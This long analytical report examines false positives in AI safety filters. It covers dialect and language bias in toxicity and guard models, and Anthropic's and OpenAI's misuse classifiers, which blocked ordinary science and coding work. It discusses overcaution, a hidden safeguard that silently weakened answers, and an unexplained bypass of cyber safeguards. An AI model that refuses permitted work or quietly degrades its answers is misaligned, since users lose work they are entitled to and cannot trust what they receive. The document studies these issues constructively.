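NSFW-T clearly reacts to particular dialects rather than to nonstandard English in general, since typos and Indian English barely changed its false positive rate. In one example, with a threshold of 0.5, a caption about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in Standard American English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

The evidence about PromptGuard is weaker. Its gap was 23 points for African American English, but about 20 even for Indian English. The typo results cover only the text classifiers, so a general sensitivity to unfamiliar wording could explain gaps of this size in all five dialects. The measure is also indirect, since Kim and colleagues point out that a change of style or a poorer image would lower the match without any censorship. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat 43.6% as the share of prompts that PromptGuard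 wrongly blocked.

Another filter, LatentGuard, flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 8.1% in African American English. Typos alone accounted for 3.1 points of that 4.3-point increase, which leaves only 1.2 points for the dialect. Without the typo control, the whole increase would have looked like dialect bias.

The study's largest gap is for Chicano English, the dialect with the weakest translations. No native speaker wrote or checked the prompts. The researchers used a second model to translate them back and a third to check whether the meaning had been preserved. The third model consistently judged that it had for 93.2% of harmless Chicano prompts, the lowest figure for any dialect, and these prompts were also the least similar to their originals. Translating back may also remove slang that the first model added, which would hide the problem from this check.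 If GPT-5.4 made the captions cruder than a Chicano speaker would, the 28-point gap partly measures a stereotype. A test with captions written by real speakers could settle this.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the safety layer is both more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers, but these failures come from different filters, so a user faces one or the other depending on which filter the service uses. NSFW-T was stricter on African American English, flagging more harmless prompts and also more harmful ones (88.1%, up from 71.6%). OpenAI's moderation tool almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it caught only 26.9% of harmful prompts in African American English, down from 30.0%. The missed prompts may not hurt dialect speakers in particular, because anyone might see the resulting picture. Missed abuse in a comment section is more likely to hurt them, since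 people who write abuse in a dialect are often addressing others who speak it.

### When matched sentences make the gap shrink

Wang and Song (2026) found in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that matching can make an apparent bias almost disappear. They asked four Chinese language models to classify the 3,728 cases in HateCheck, a public set of short hateful and harmless statements. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

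HateCheck uses the same 421 sentence templates for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. On the 96 harmless templates, GLM's false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other six groups. That is a difference of three or four sentences, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.8 points. The rest of the original gap came from sentences that HateCheck includes only for some groups. Of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people, eight contained reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way.

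This is good evidence that GLM seldom penalises a sentence just for mentioning Black people, but much weaker evidence that Black users' posts are seldom wrongly blocked, because the matching removed the sentences that the model handled worst. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless posts, whoever writes them, and 50% of harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur. If a tenth of one group's harmless posts contain such a word and none of another group's do, the false positive rates are 6.8% and 2%. A matched test that removed the posts containing slurs would miss this gap.

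The matched test therefore mostly changes our view of who bears the burden, from people whom others mention to people who use certain words. Adding harmless sentences about Black people to the training data would do little for someone who is blocked for using a reclaimed slur. An operator could reply that it bans slurs whoever uses them, because a filter that allows every slur that might be harmless will let abuse through. That rule is defensible, but it also silences people who use slurs without abusing anyone.

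Another of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counter-speech statements, which quote hate speech in order to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups mentioned, so a matched test would show no disparity. But people who receive more abuse probably quote and challenge it more often, and so are wrongly flagged more often.

### Reclaimed slurs in other filters

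In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so it was in effect detecting the slur itself. WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots, so a platform that used it to moderate posts would be partly to blame for the false positives.

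Agreement with the community's judgements was low for every system. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly all of them did no better than chance. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community, information a filter usually doesn't have. The same post may be friendly from one person and an insult from another, and a filter can't distinguish the two from the text alone, however much it is trained.

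Similar failures occur in AutoMod, the tool that screens chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested it by sending over 107,000 comments to accounts set up for the purpose. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. It also let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets, but removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. These are the worst results among several datasets and don't represent ordinary chat, but they show that a filter relying on slurs can block harmless messages while missing hateful ones.

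### Whose label counts

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured how much people disagree about what is harmful. For their dataset, DIVE, they recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by ethnicity, age and gender. The raters scored how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, each shown with its prompt.

Black raters tended to give higher harm scores than white raters, and women higher scores than men. A random Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a random white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and barely above 50% between the youngest and oldest raters. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

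Modest differences like these can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a realistic size for a safety evaluation. Out of 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else considered safe. The panels would therefore disagree about whether a filter that blocked those images was producing false positives.

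A filter's published false positive rate depends on who labels the comments. In an invented example, a filter flags 100 of 1,000 comments. One panel considers 70 of the flagged comments harmful, along with 50 that passed, so the filter wrongly flagged 30 of 880 harmless comments, or 3.4%. A second panel considers only 40 of the flagged comments harmful, along with 20 that passed. By its labels, the same filter wrongly flagged 60 of 940 harmless comments, or 6.4%, nearly double the first rate.

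Rastogi and colleagues also compared their diverse raters with two safety classifiers and with raters trained in a company-style safety policy. Both classifiers and the policy-trained raters missed many images in the bias category that the diverse raters found harmful. Adding raters from minority groups might therefore lead a filter to block more. In contrast, Sap and colleagues found that raters who knew more about a tweet's dialect called it offensive less often. Both results make sense if people who know a community are better at recognising both insults aimed at it and its friendly speech.

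DIVE doesn't show that each group has a single view. Agreement among all raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Latinx raters as a whole agreed with each other no more than they agreed with everyone else. The researchers also chose images that had divided earlier raters, so disagreement about everyday content is probably smaller, and images may divide people differently from text. Given this uncertainty, an operator can calculate its false positive rate with labels from more than one panel. If the rate differs a lot between panels, the operator is choosing whose judgement to enforce, and it should be able to explain the choice.

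### Other languages and guard models

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult and included statements that quote or deny a hateful claim. The hateful cases contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows three of the systems. The Hindi is in Latin script, as people often write it online.

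| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

These systems flag little Hindi because they recognise little of it, so the fact that Hindi speakers get the fewest false positives doesn't show that the systems treat them best. The word list is the extreme case, since its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text being checked and match nothing.

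Sabadin and colleagues argue that PolyGuard has a higher false positive rate in Arabic than in any other language, and a higher miss rate than in any language except Hindi. Their evidence is strong for misses but not for false positives. The false positive rates for Arabic, the highest, and Hindi, the lowest, differ by 12.3 percentage points, and by the researchers' own calculation chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 points. Comparing the highest and lowest of many groups tends to exaggerate differences. If a filter had a true false positive rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester used 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by 9.2 points on average.

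The harmless cases in the table were chosen to resemble hate, and both guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots, so the high rates don't mean that PolyGuard would block most ordinary Arabic messages. The rates are far lower on ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its new guard model blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests on average, and well under 1% of harmless requests that included images. These averages don't show whether some groups' requests are wrongly blocked more often than others'.

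The language study has three authors, all of whom work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that makes moderation software based on behaviour rather than vocabulary. They therefore have an interest in showing that existing systems rely on words. They used public test data and released their results, so the figures are easy to check. Their claim that detecting behaviour would be fairer remains untested.

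Chatbots can also refuse requests without a separate filter, and dialect may have the opposite effect on these refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that refusal rates differed between groups when users stated their identity, but that writing in dialect lowered refusals for every group. On political prompts, the chance of a refusal fell from 8.2% to almost zero. Dialect speakers may therefore get fewer wrong refusals from a chatbot but more wrong blocks from the filter in front of it. They may also get answers to some requests that the chatbot should have refused. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) likewise found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to trick the model.

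### Which remedies work

The oldest remedy is to train the filter on more harmless text containing the words it wrongly treats as signs of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms. The chance that the filter scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0% on their template sentences, but barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the balancing. The method takes little work, but it only helps with words that someone has thought to include.

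Balancing dialects in the training data had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on Standard American English, its false positive rates for the five dialects differed from its rate for Standard American English by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of each variety eliminated the gap, and including just 1% dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points. When only 0.5% of the data was in dialect, showing the classifier those examples more often cut the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, although the results varied widely between training runs.

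These figures are probably too optimistic. The balanced classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time, which suggests the test was easy. All the harmless prompts came from photo captions and all the harmful ones from another collection, so the classifier could succeed partly by learning to tell the two collections apart. The same language model also wrote the dialect text for both training and testing. The experiment shows that missing data can cause the bias, but a developer would need real speech from each community to know how much data is needed to remove the bias.

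Changing the written rules is easier than retraining, but the results are mixed. Chance and Chang gave several models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved the labels from some models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3's worse. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 couldn't be adjusted this way. When Chance and Chang gave the guard model ShieldGemma a rule that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The rule helped the people it was meant for but also made real abuse more likely to pass. Chance and Chang consider this a general loosening, although the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model became slightly better at telling the two apart.

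Giving a model a definition of hate speech can also have side effects. Two of Wang and Song's models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt didn't reliably close either gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and after it was added, one model passed hateful statements about them that it had previously caught. An operator that rewrites its rules to protect one group should test the others again.

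Some safeguards look fair because they rarely intervene, which makes it easy to achieve equal false positive rates across dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a picture as it is generated, over-censored fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect that Kim and colleagues tested. But it also left more than half of the harmful test pictures harmful in every dialect, while PromptGuard left at most about 15%.

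More capable models help some groups much more than others. In nine of the eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the larger version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the small one at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones, but it was hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Native speakers separated the same Arabic cases well, so the cases themselves don't explain the lack of improvement in Arabic.

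Human review is therefore the obvious remedy for poorly served languages, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak them. This depends on the filter's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM's confidence scores predicted its mistakes well, but MiniMax's confidence was at least 90% in 84% of the cases it got wrong. An operator that sent moderators only low-confidence cases would leave most of MiniMax's mistakes uncorrected.

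The operator can also change what happens to flagged comments. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that removes every comment above a toxicity threshold, where a bias against the word "gay" silences people who use it. If the site instead holds all comments for review and moderators start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner and other comments later. If the site publishes each batch of reviewed comments together, everyone may wait equally long despite the bias.

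## Testing the misuse classifiers of frontier AI models

Toxicity filters often wrongly stop people because of how they write, whereas most of the evidence about misuse classifiers, which guard the strongest AI models, concerns people's occupations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented because the company has explained its reasoning at length and outside groups have measured how often the classifiers interrupt harmless work.

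### From written rules to a blocked request

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of rival frontier models, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it added detailed exemptions for harmless uses to the written rules and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After retraining the classifier on new examples, Anthropic checked that it still generally fired on harmful requests and on research that could also be used to make weapons.

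Any of these steps can introduce errors. The rules may cover work that most people consider harmless, or the training data may contain too few examples of how nurses and programmers write. The classifier may learn a shortcut, such as flagging any text that contains biological vocabulary. The user sees the same notice whatever the cause, so only the developer can find out what needs fixing.

Products respond differently when a classifier flags a request, a file or an answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the Claude apps send the request to the latest model in the less capable Opus line and tell the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The same false positive can therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer but stop a developer's product from working.

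*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 56%, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. Yet the company's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone who looked only at the index would have concluded that the safeguards barely affected users.

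A fallback can still reduce performance on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may exist because the interrupted tasks were harder.

### Why harmless work falls inside the safety margin

Anthropic made its safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic has since published what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

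| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
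| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to an attack, security training | Allow, though the margin catches some |

In a penetration test, a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The tester's requests can look exactly like a criminal's, because the only difference is the owner's permission, which the classifier cannot detect. Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk category includes the daily work of security professionals. These professionals therefore lose access for work that the rules cover, and also for harmless tasks, such as reading logs, that fall within the margin.

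Biology has the same problem, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Rephrasing the request wouldn't help an honest vaccine researcher much, because the work itself involves the dangerous step.

Anthropic also uses the margin as a buffer against breaches. People will sometimes find a way past a classifier, but most breaches unlock only a narrow range of requests. If the margin is wide, a small breach will probably expose something harmless. This is a good argument for blocking more than the rules require, even if the classifier sorts ordinary requests perfectly.

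### The launch with almost all biology blocked

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and concluded that it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

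Some of the evidence came from small trials. In one, seven chemists with PhDs who used the model did significantly better than three others who had only the internet. Biologists who tested the model said it made expert research faster and broader. Testers also found that it made arithmetic errors in chemistry and suggested weak ideas for new approaches. These results don't establish how much the model would help a real attacker, but they make the company's worry reasonable, and a mistake in this field could kill a great many people.

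Anthropic estimates that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. Less than three months before the launch, only a handful of organisations had been allowed to use a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A biologist whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 still got the model that had been Anthropic's best generally available one the day before. Compared with a delay, the biologist lost little and most other users gained a stronger model. This is the best defence of the launch, but it gets weaker the longer biologists wait while everyone else benefits.

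Users soon found that the gate stopped far more than research. Claburn reported that the disease modeller whose "hello!" set off a fallback had the same trouble on the first message of "essentially every session" on his account. Other users complained of fallbacks when they edited the résumé of a security specialist or worked on software for managing a laboratory. Osmani, a software developer, lost access to Fable 5 when he asked "What is a cell?", when he asked for help with nicotine withdrawal, and when his code contained a variable named DNA. He thought that any word containing "bio" would trigger the gate, but his example was "dependency", which doesn't contain those letters, so he was probably wrong about the cause, though the fallback may well have happened.

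Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune. Complaints like these prove that the errors happened but can't show how often, because people seldom post about requests that worked.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured false positives using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session and asked only for the letter of the answer. It did the same with Opus 4.8, which answered all 120.

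| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Blocking it protected nobody, since the answer is in school biology textbooks and Opus 4.8 gave it.

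The overall error rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested. It would have been 0% with only mathematics and philosophy, and 100% with only high-school biology. The results for each subject are more useful, even with so few questions. If 15 out of 15 biology questions are blocked, the true block rate for similar questions is very likely above 75%.

The test shows that the classifier did not let school biology through while blocking virology. The test's write-up also concludes that the classifier blocks school biology more often than virology, but that is less certain. Even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike, a gap as large as 15 against 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

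These blocks appeared as hard errors, not fallbacks, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When several AI agents share a job, one such error can halt the whole job. A company that processes medical documents could lose a night's work because a classifier blocked one harmless paragraph.

Other evaluators found very different rates because they asked about different things. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and the Agents' Last Exam evaluators saw refusals on about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The Vals AI result seems to contradict the exam test, in which the classifier blocked no computer security questions. The classifier may allow factual questions and block practical tasks, but the two sets of questions could also differ in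 other ways.

### 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries

Anthropic's launch figure was less than 5% of sessions. But Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, attributes to Anthropic the claim that fallbacks affect about 0.05% of queries. That number deserves less trust because it isn't in the launch post.

Both figures could be correct, because a session may contain many queries. Each session with a fallback includes at least one flagged query, so there can't be more flagged sessions than flagged queries. That gives

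average queries per session ≥ share of sessions flagged ÷ share of queries flagged

If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback, sessions would have to average at least 0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = 100 queries. That is a lot for a chat but plausible for a programming agent, if each of its steps counts as a query. "Less than 5%" could also mean 1%, in which case an average of 20 queries would be enough.

The smaller figure understates what users lose, because a conversation in the apps stays on the weaker model after a fallback. Suppose the gate flags the tenth message in a conversation of 50 and the user carries on. The gate flagged only one of the 50 messages (2%), but the weaker model answered 41 (82%).

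Neither average measures how often biologists have fallbacks. Anthropic could truthfully say "less than 5%" even if every session with a biologist had a fallback. For example, if biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and other users had fallbacks in 2% of theirs, the overall share of sessions with fallbacks would be 4.9%.

The separate estimate of 0.03% of traffic covers only the hidden safeguard against developing rival models. The original system card, which Willison quotes, adds that the effect would be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests.

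### Making the hidden restriction visible

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid that safeguard because it takes time to make a visible one robust against people probing it for gaps. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, and Anthropic expected very few false positives from it.

That argument leaves out how much harm each error does. In an invented example, a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers, and each one wastes eight hours because the researcher blames their own code, for a total of 800 hours. A visible safeguard that wrongly stops 300 requests, with 20 minutes lost on each, wastes only 100 hours. Without complaints from users, Anthropic would also have had trouble checking whether its false positives were few.

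On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible but kept the restriction, which Willison wanted dropped. In the system card, Anthropic justifies the restriction by the danger of helping other developers build powerful systems without equally good safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another reason in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, which is that the company doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States in AI chips and the software that runs on them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

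### A tighter cyber classifier

On 12 June the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The additional false positives therefore affected mostly programmers, few of whom were involved in security research.

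By Anthropic's own account, the technique had only exposed routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The breach was inside the safety margin. A margin is supposed to make small breaches tolerable, but Anthropic responded to this one by blocking more harmless work. If every breach has that result, the margin will keep growing, and more of ordinary users' harmless work will be blocked each time. Anthropic had little choice here, since the alternative may have been a longer suspension, which would have hurt programmers much more than some extra fallbacks.

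### The August retraining and later models

On 7 August Anthropic announced that its retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company expected the most improvement on everyday health and study questions, such as what a lab result means, and some for clinicians. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

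The improvement probably left researchers with a larger share of the remaining fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a week, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. If the new one causes 50 on everyday questions and still 100 on research, total fallbacks have fallen by 85%, but researchers' share has risen from 10% to 67%.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, reports the same 85% improvement only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, not for all biology fallbacks. An auditor should ask which description is right, because the narrower one gives no information about researchers.

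The retraining also raises the question of whether the original gate was too broad. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, two more months of work before launch would have prevented most of the early fallbacks. But in its announcement, Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, and gives no miss rate from before or after the retraining. The drop in fallbacks could have come from a better classifier, narrower rules or a looser threshold, and only a better classifier reduces false positives without letting more dangerous requests through.

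Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The announcement also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5's safeguards often prevented. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in programs without their source code still fall back.

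Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The remaining safeguards may therefore prevent Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could, although some of the gap could be random variation.

The gate has also spread to cheaper models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as a remedy for Fable 5's frequent refusals of harmless science questions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions because it is less capable of the long research tasks that worry the company. But its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Biologists without special access therefore stay on Opus 5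 for dual-use work while other Opus users move to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The error figures for earlier versions may not apply to it, because the company can change a classifier's rules or threshold at any time.

### Paying for a refused request

Whether Anthropic charges for a refused request depends on when the block happens and, if it happens before any output, which classifier fired:

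- **Before any output, for biology, distillation or frontier model development:** the customer pays.
- **Before any output, for any other reason, including cybersecurity:** the customer pays nothing.
- **Partway through an answer:** the customer pays for the input and for the text produced so far.

If another model then answers, the customer also pays for that answer at that model's price. Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of having the second model process the conversation from the start.

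Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt attacks. This makes sense, because someone searching for a gap may need thousands of attempts, and free refusals would make the search cheap. Anthropic adds that it charges in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

Anthropic doesn't publish its classifiers' false-positive rates, and those rates leave out blocks on legitimate virology, which it counts as correct. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If refused requests are charged at the usual price, a researcher who attaches 200,000 tokens of papers pays $2 for a refusal. At that price, 500 such requests from an automated system would cost $1,000 and return no answers. Refunds for blocks that Anthropic accepts were wrong would help honest customers and leave most of the cost on attackers.

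### OpenAI's checks on accounts and organisations

OpenAI also blocks requests before it is sure that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level anyway, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the level. It acknowledged that passing those tests was necessary but not sufficient for real attacks, since the tests use simplified systems with fewer defences. The precaution is sensible, but defenders bear the false positives even if the model turns out to be less dangerous than OpenAI feared.

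OpenAI differs more from Anthropic in what happens after repeated flags. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 guidance for GPT-5.6, a high volume of apparently risky requests can lead to extra checks on every request from the account, even those unrelated to biology or security, on the two larger versions of the model, Sol and Terra. A security analyst who spends the morning investigating an attack may then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet.

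OpenAI also planned to apply the checks across both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, so work in one could slow down the other. The checks are temporary, but new flags extend them, so people whose jobs keep producing flags may rarely be free of them. If each check adds 15 seconds, an analyst who sends 200 requests a day would wait an extra 50 minutes a day.

The user can retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version that doesn't run these checks. OpenAI leaves that choice to the user, while Anthropic's apps switch models unless the user turns this off. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't lift the checks on an account.

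OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to its API. If an organisation's users lack separate identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI says human review and warnings come before it revokes a single user's access, but its guidance doesn't promise the same before it cuts off an organisation.

Suppose a company has 400 users, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of wrongly setting off a revocation. If the company uses identifiers, each user's monthly risk of losing access by mistake is 0.1%. If it doesn't, a mistaken revocation set off by any one user cuts off all 400, so the risk rises to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. The employees who lose access didn't decide whether to use identifiers, and most probably don't know that the setting exists.

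OpenAI may also block individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it not to retain their data, sometimes in the middle of an answer. It can't look back over these accounts' past conversations for patterns of misuse, which is probably why it acts on single requests. Customers with strict confidentiality duties, such as hospitals and law firms, are likely to want this arrangement, so more of their requests may be wrongly blocked.

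### Which occupations bear the burden

The clearest differences are between kinds of work. The table covers Anthropic's Fable models, for users without special access.

| Who | What the gate stops | Change since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research biologists and drug developers | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Still falls back |
| Clinicians, patients and students | Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework | Far fewer fallbacks since August |
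| Security staff | Penetration testing, exploits and some defensive work | Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws, but the first two still fall back |
| Software developers | Debugging, and code that uses biological or security terms | More flags from July, then fewer with Fable 5.1 |
| Developers of frontier AI models | Training infrastructure and chip design | Still restricted, but now with a notice |

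The published figures aren't enough to calculate each group's burden. That would require the number of legitimate requests from each occupation, the share wrongly blocked and the harm caused by each block. The exam test gives rough false positive rates for a few school and college subjects, but nobody knows how closely a nurse's questions resemble the exam questions.

The complaints are also a biased sample. Programmers and scientists know how to file a bug report and have an audience on social media. Someone who asks about nicotine withdrawal and gets an answer from a weaker model will probably read it without complaining. The burden on patients at launch may therefore have been larger than the public record suggests, even if each patient lost very little.

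Vetted professionals can apply for looser safeguards through a verified access programme. This doesn't help a student whose biology homework triggers a fallback, and it would make little sense to vet someone to do homework, so fixing errors on ordinary questions requires a better classifier.

### Missing results by language, country and group

Neither Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5's safeguards nor OpenAI's guidance on its extra checks gives an error rate for any language, country or demographic group. Fable 5's system card lists benchmark results in several languages, but these measure how well the model answers questions, not how often a classifier blocks harmless ones.

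There are good reasons to expect Anthropic's classifiers to make different errors in different languages and dialects. The guard models in the previous section did, and Anthropic also trains its classifiers on examples. If most of those examples are in English, a classifier could wrongly flag a harmless medical question in Bengali or miss a dangerous one. The evidence from other guard models doesn't show which error would be more common here.

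Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it decides whether to block requests to Opus 5 and 5.5, but its help page doesn't list them. If the signals include an account's age or payment history, they could make the gate stricter for new users and for people in countries where few have credit cards. They could also reduce false positives for established users, which is presumably the aim. Determining whether one group gains at another's expense would require error rates for each group.

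Occupation can also hide demographic differences. For example, a classifier that often misjudges clinical questions may wrongly block more women than men because most nurses are women, even if it treats the same question the same way whoever asks it.

Anthropic could measure some of this now. It adopted a rule at launch to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. Some business customers have since become exempt, but the company could still draw a random sample of requests in each major language and have fluent speakers with the right expertise judge the flagged ones. It could do this without knowing anyone's ethnicity or gender.

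Outsiders could run a simpler version by having native speakers write matching sets of harmless questions in several languages. They would need about 430 questions in each language, many more than the exam test used, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%. The questions should come from several fields, because mathematics questions alone would pass in every language and virology questions alone might fail in all of them.

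## Verified access programmes and who can use them

A misuse classifier can't detect whether a penetration tester has permission from the system's owner, so Anthropic and OpenAI also check who the user is. They loosen the gate for people and organisations they have vetted and keep it strict for the general public.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues for giving vetted users broader access, and acknowledges that restrictions on ambiguous requests have caused friction for people acting in good faith. Vetting gives the company information that the request doesn't contain. It also adds a second gate with its own false positives, because the company may reject an honest applicant.

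### The cybersecurity programmes

Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers. Each loosens the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the higher tiers permit riskier work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
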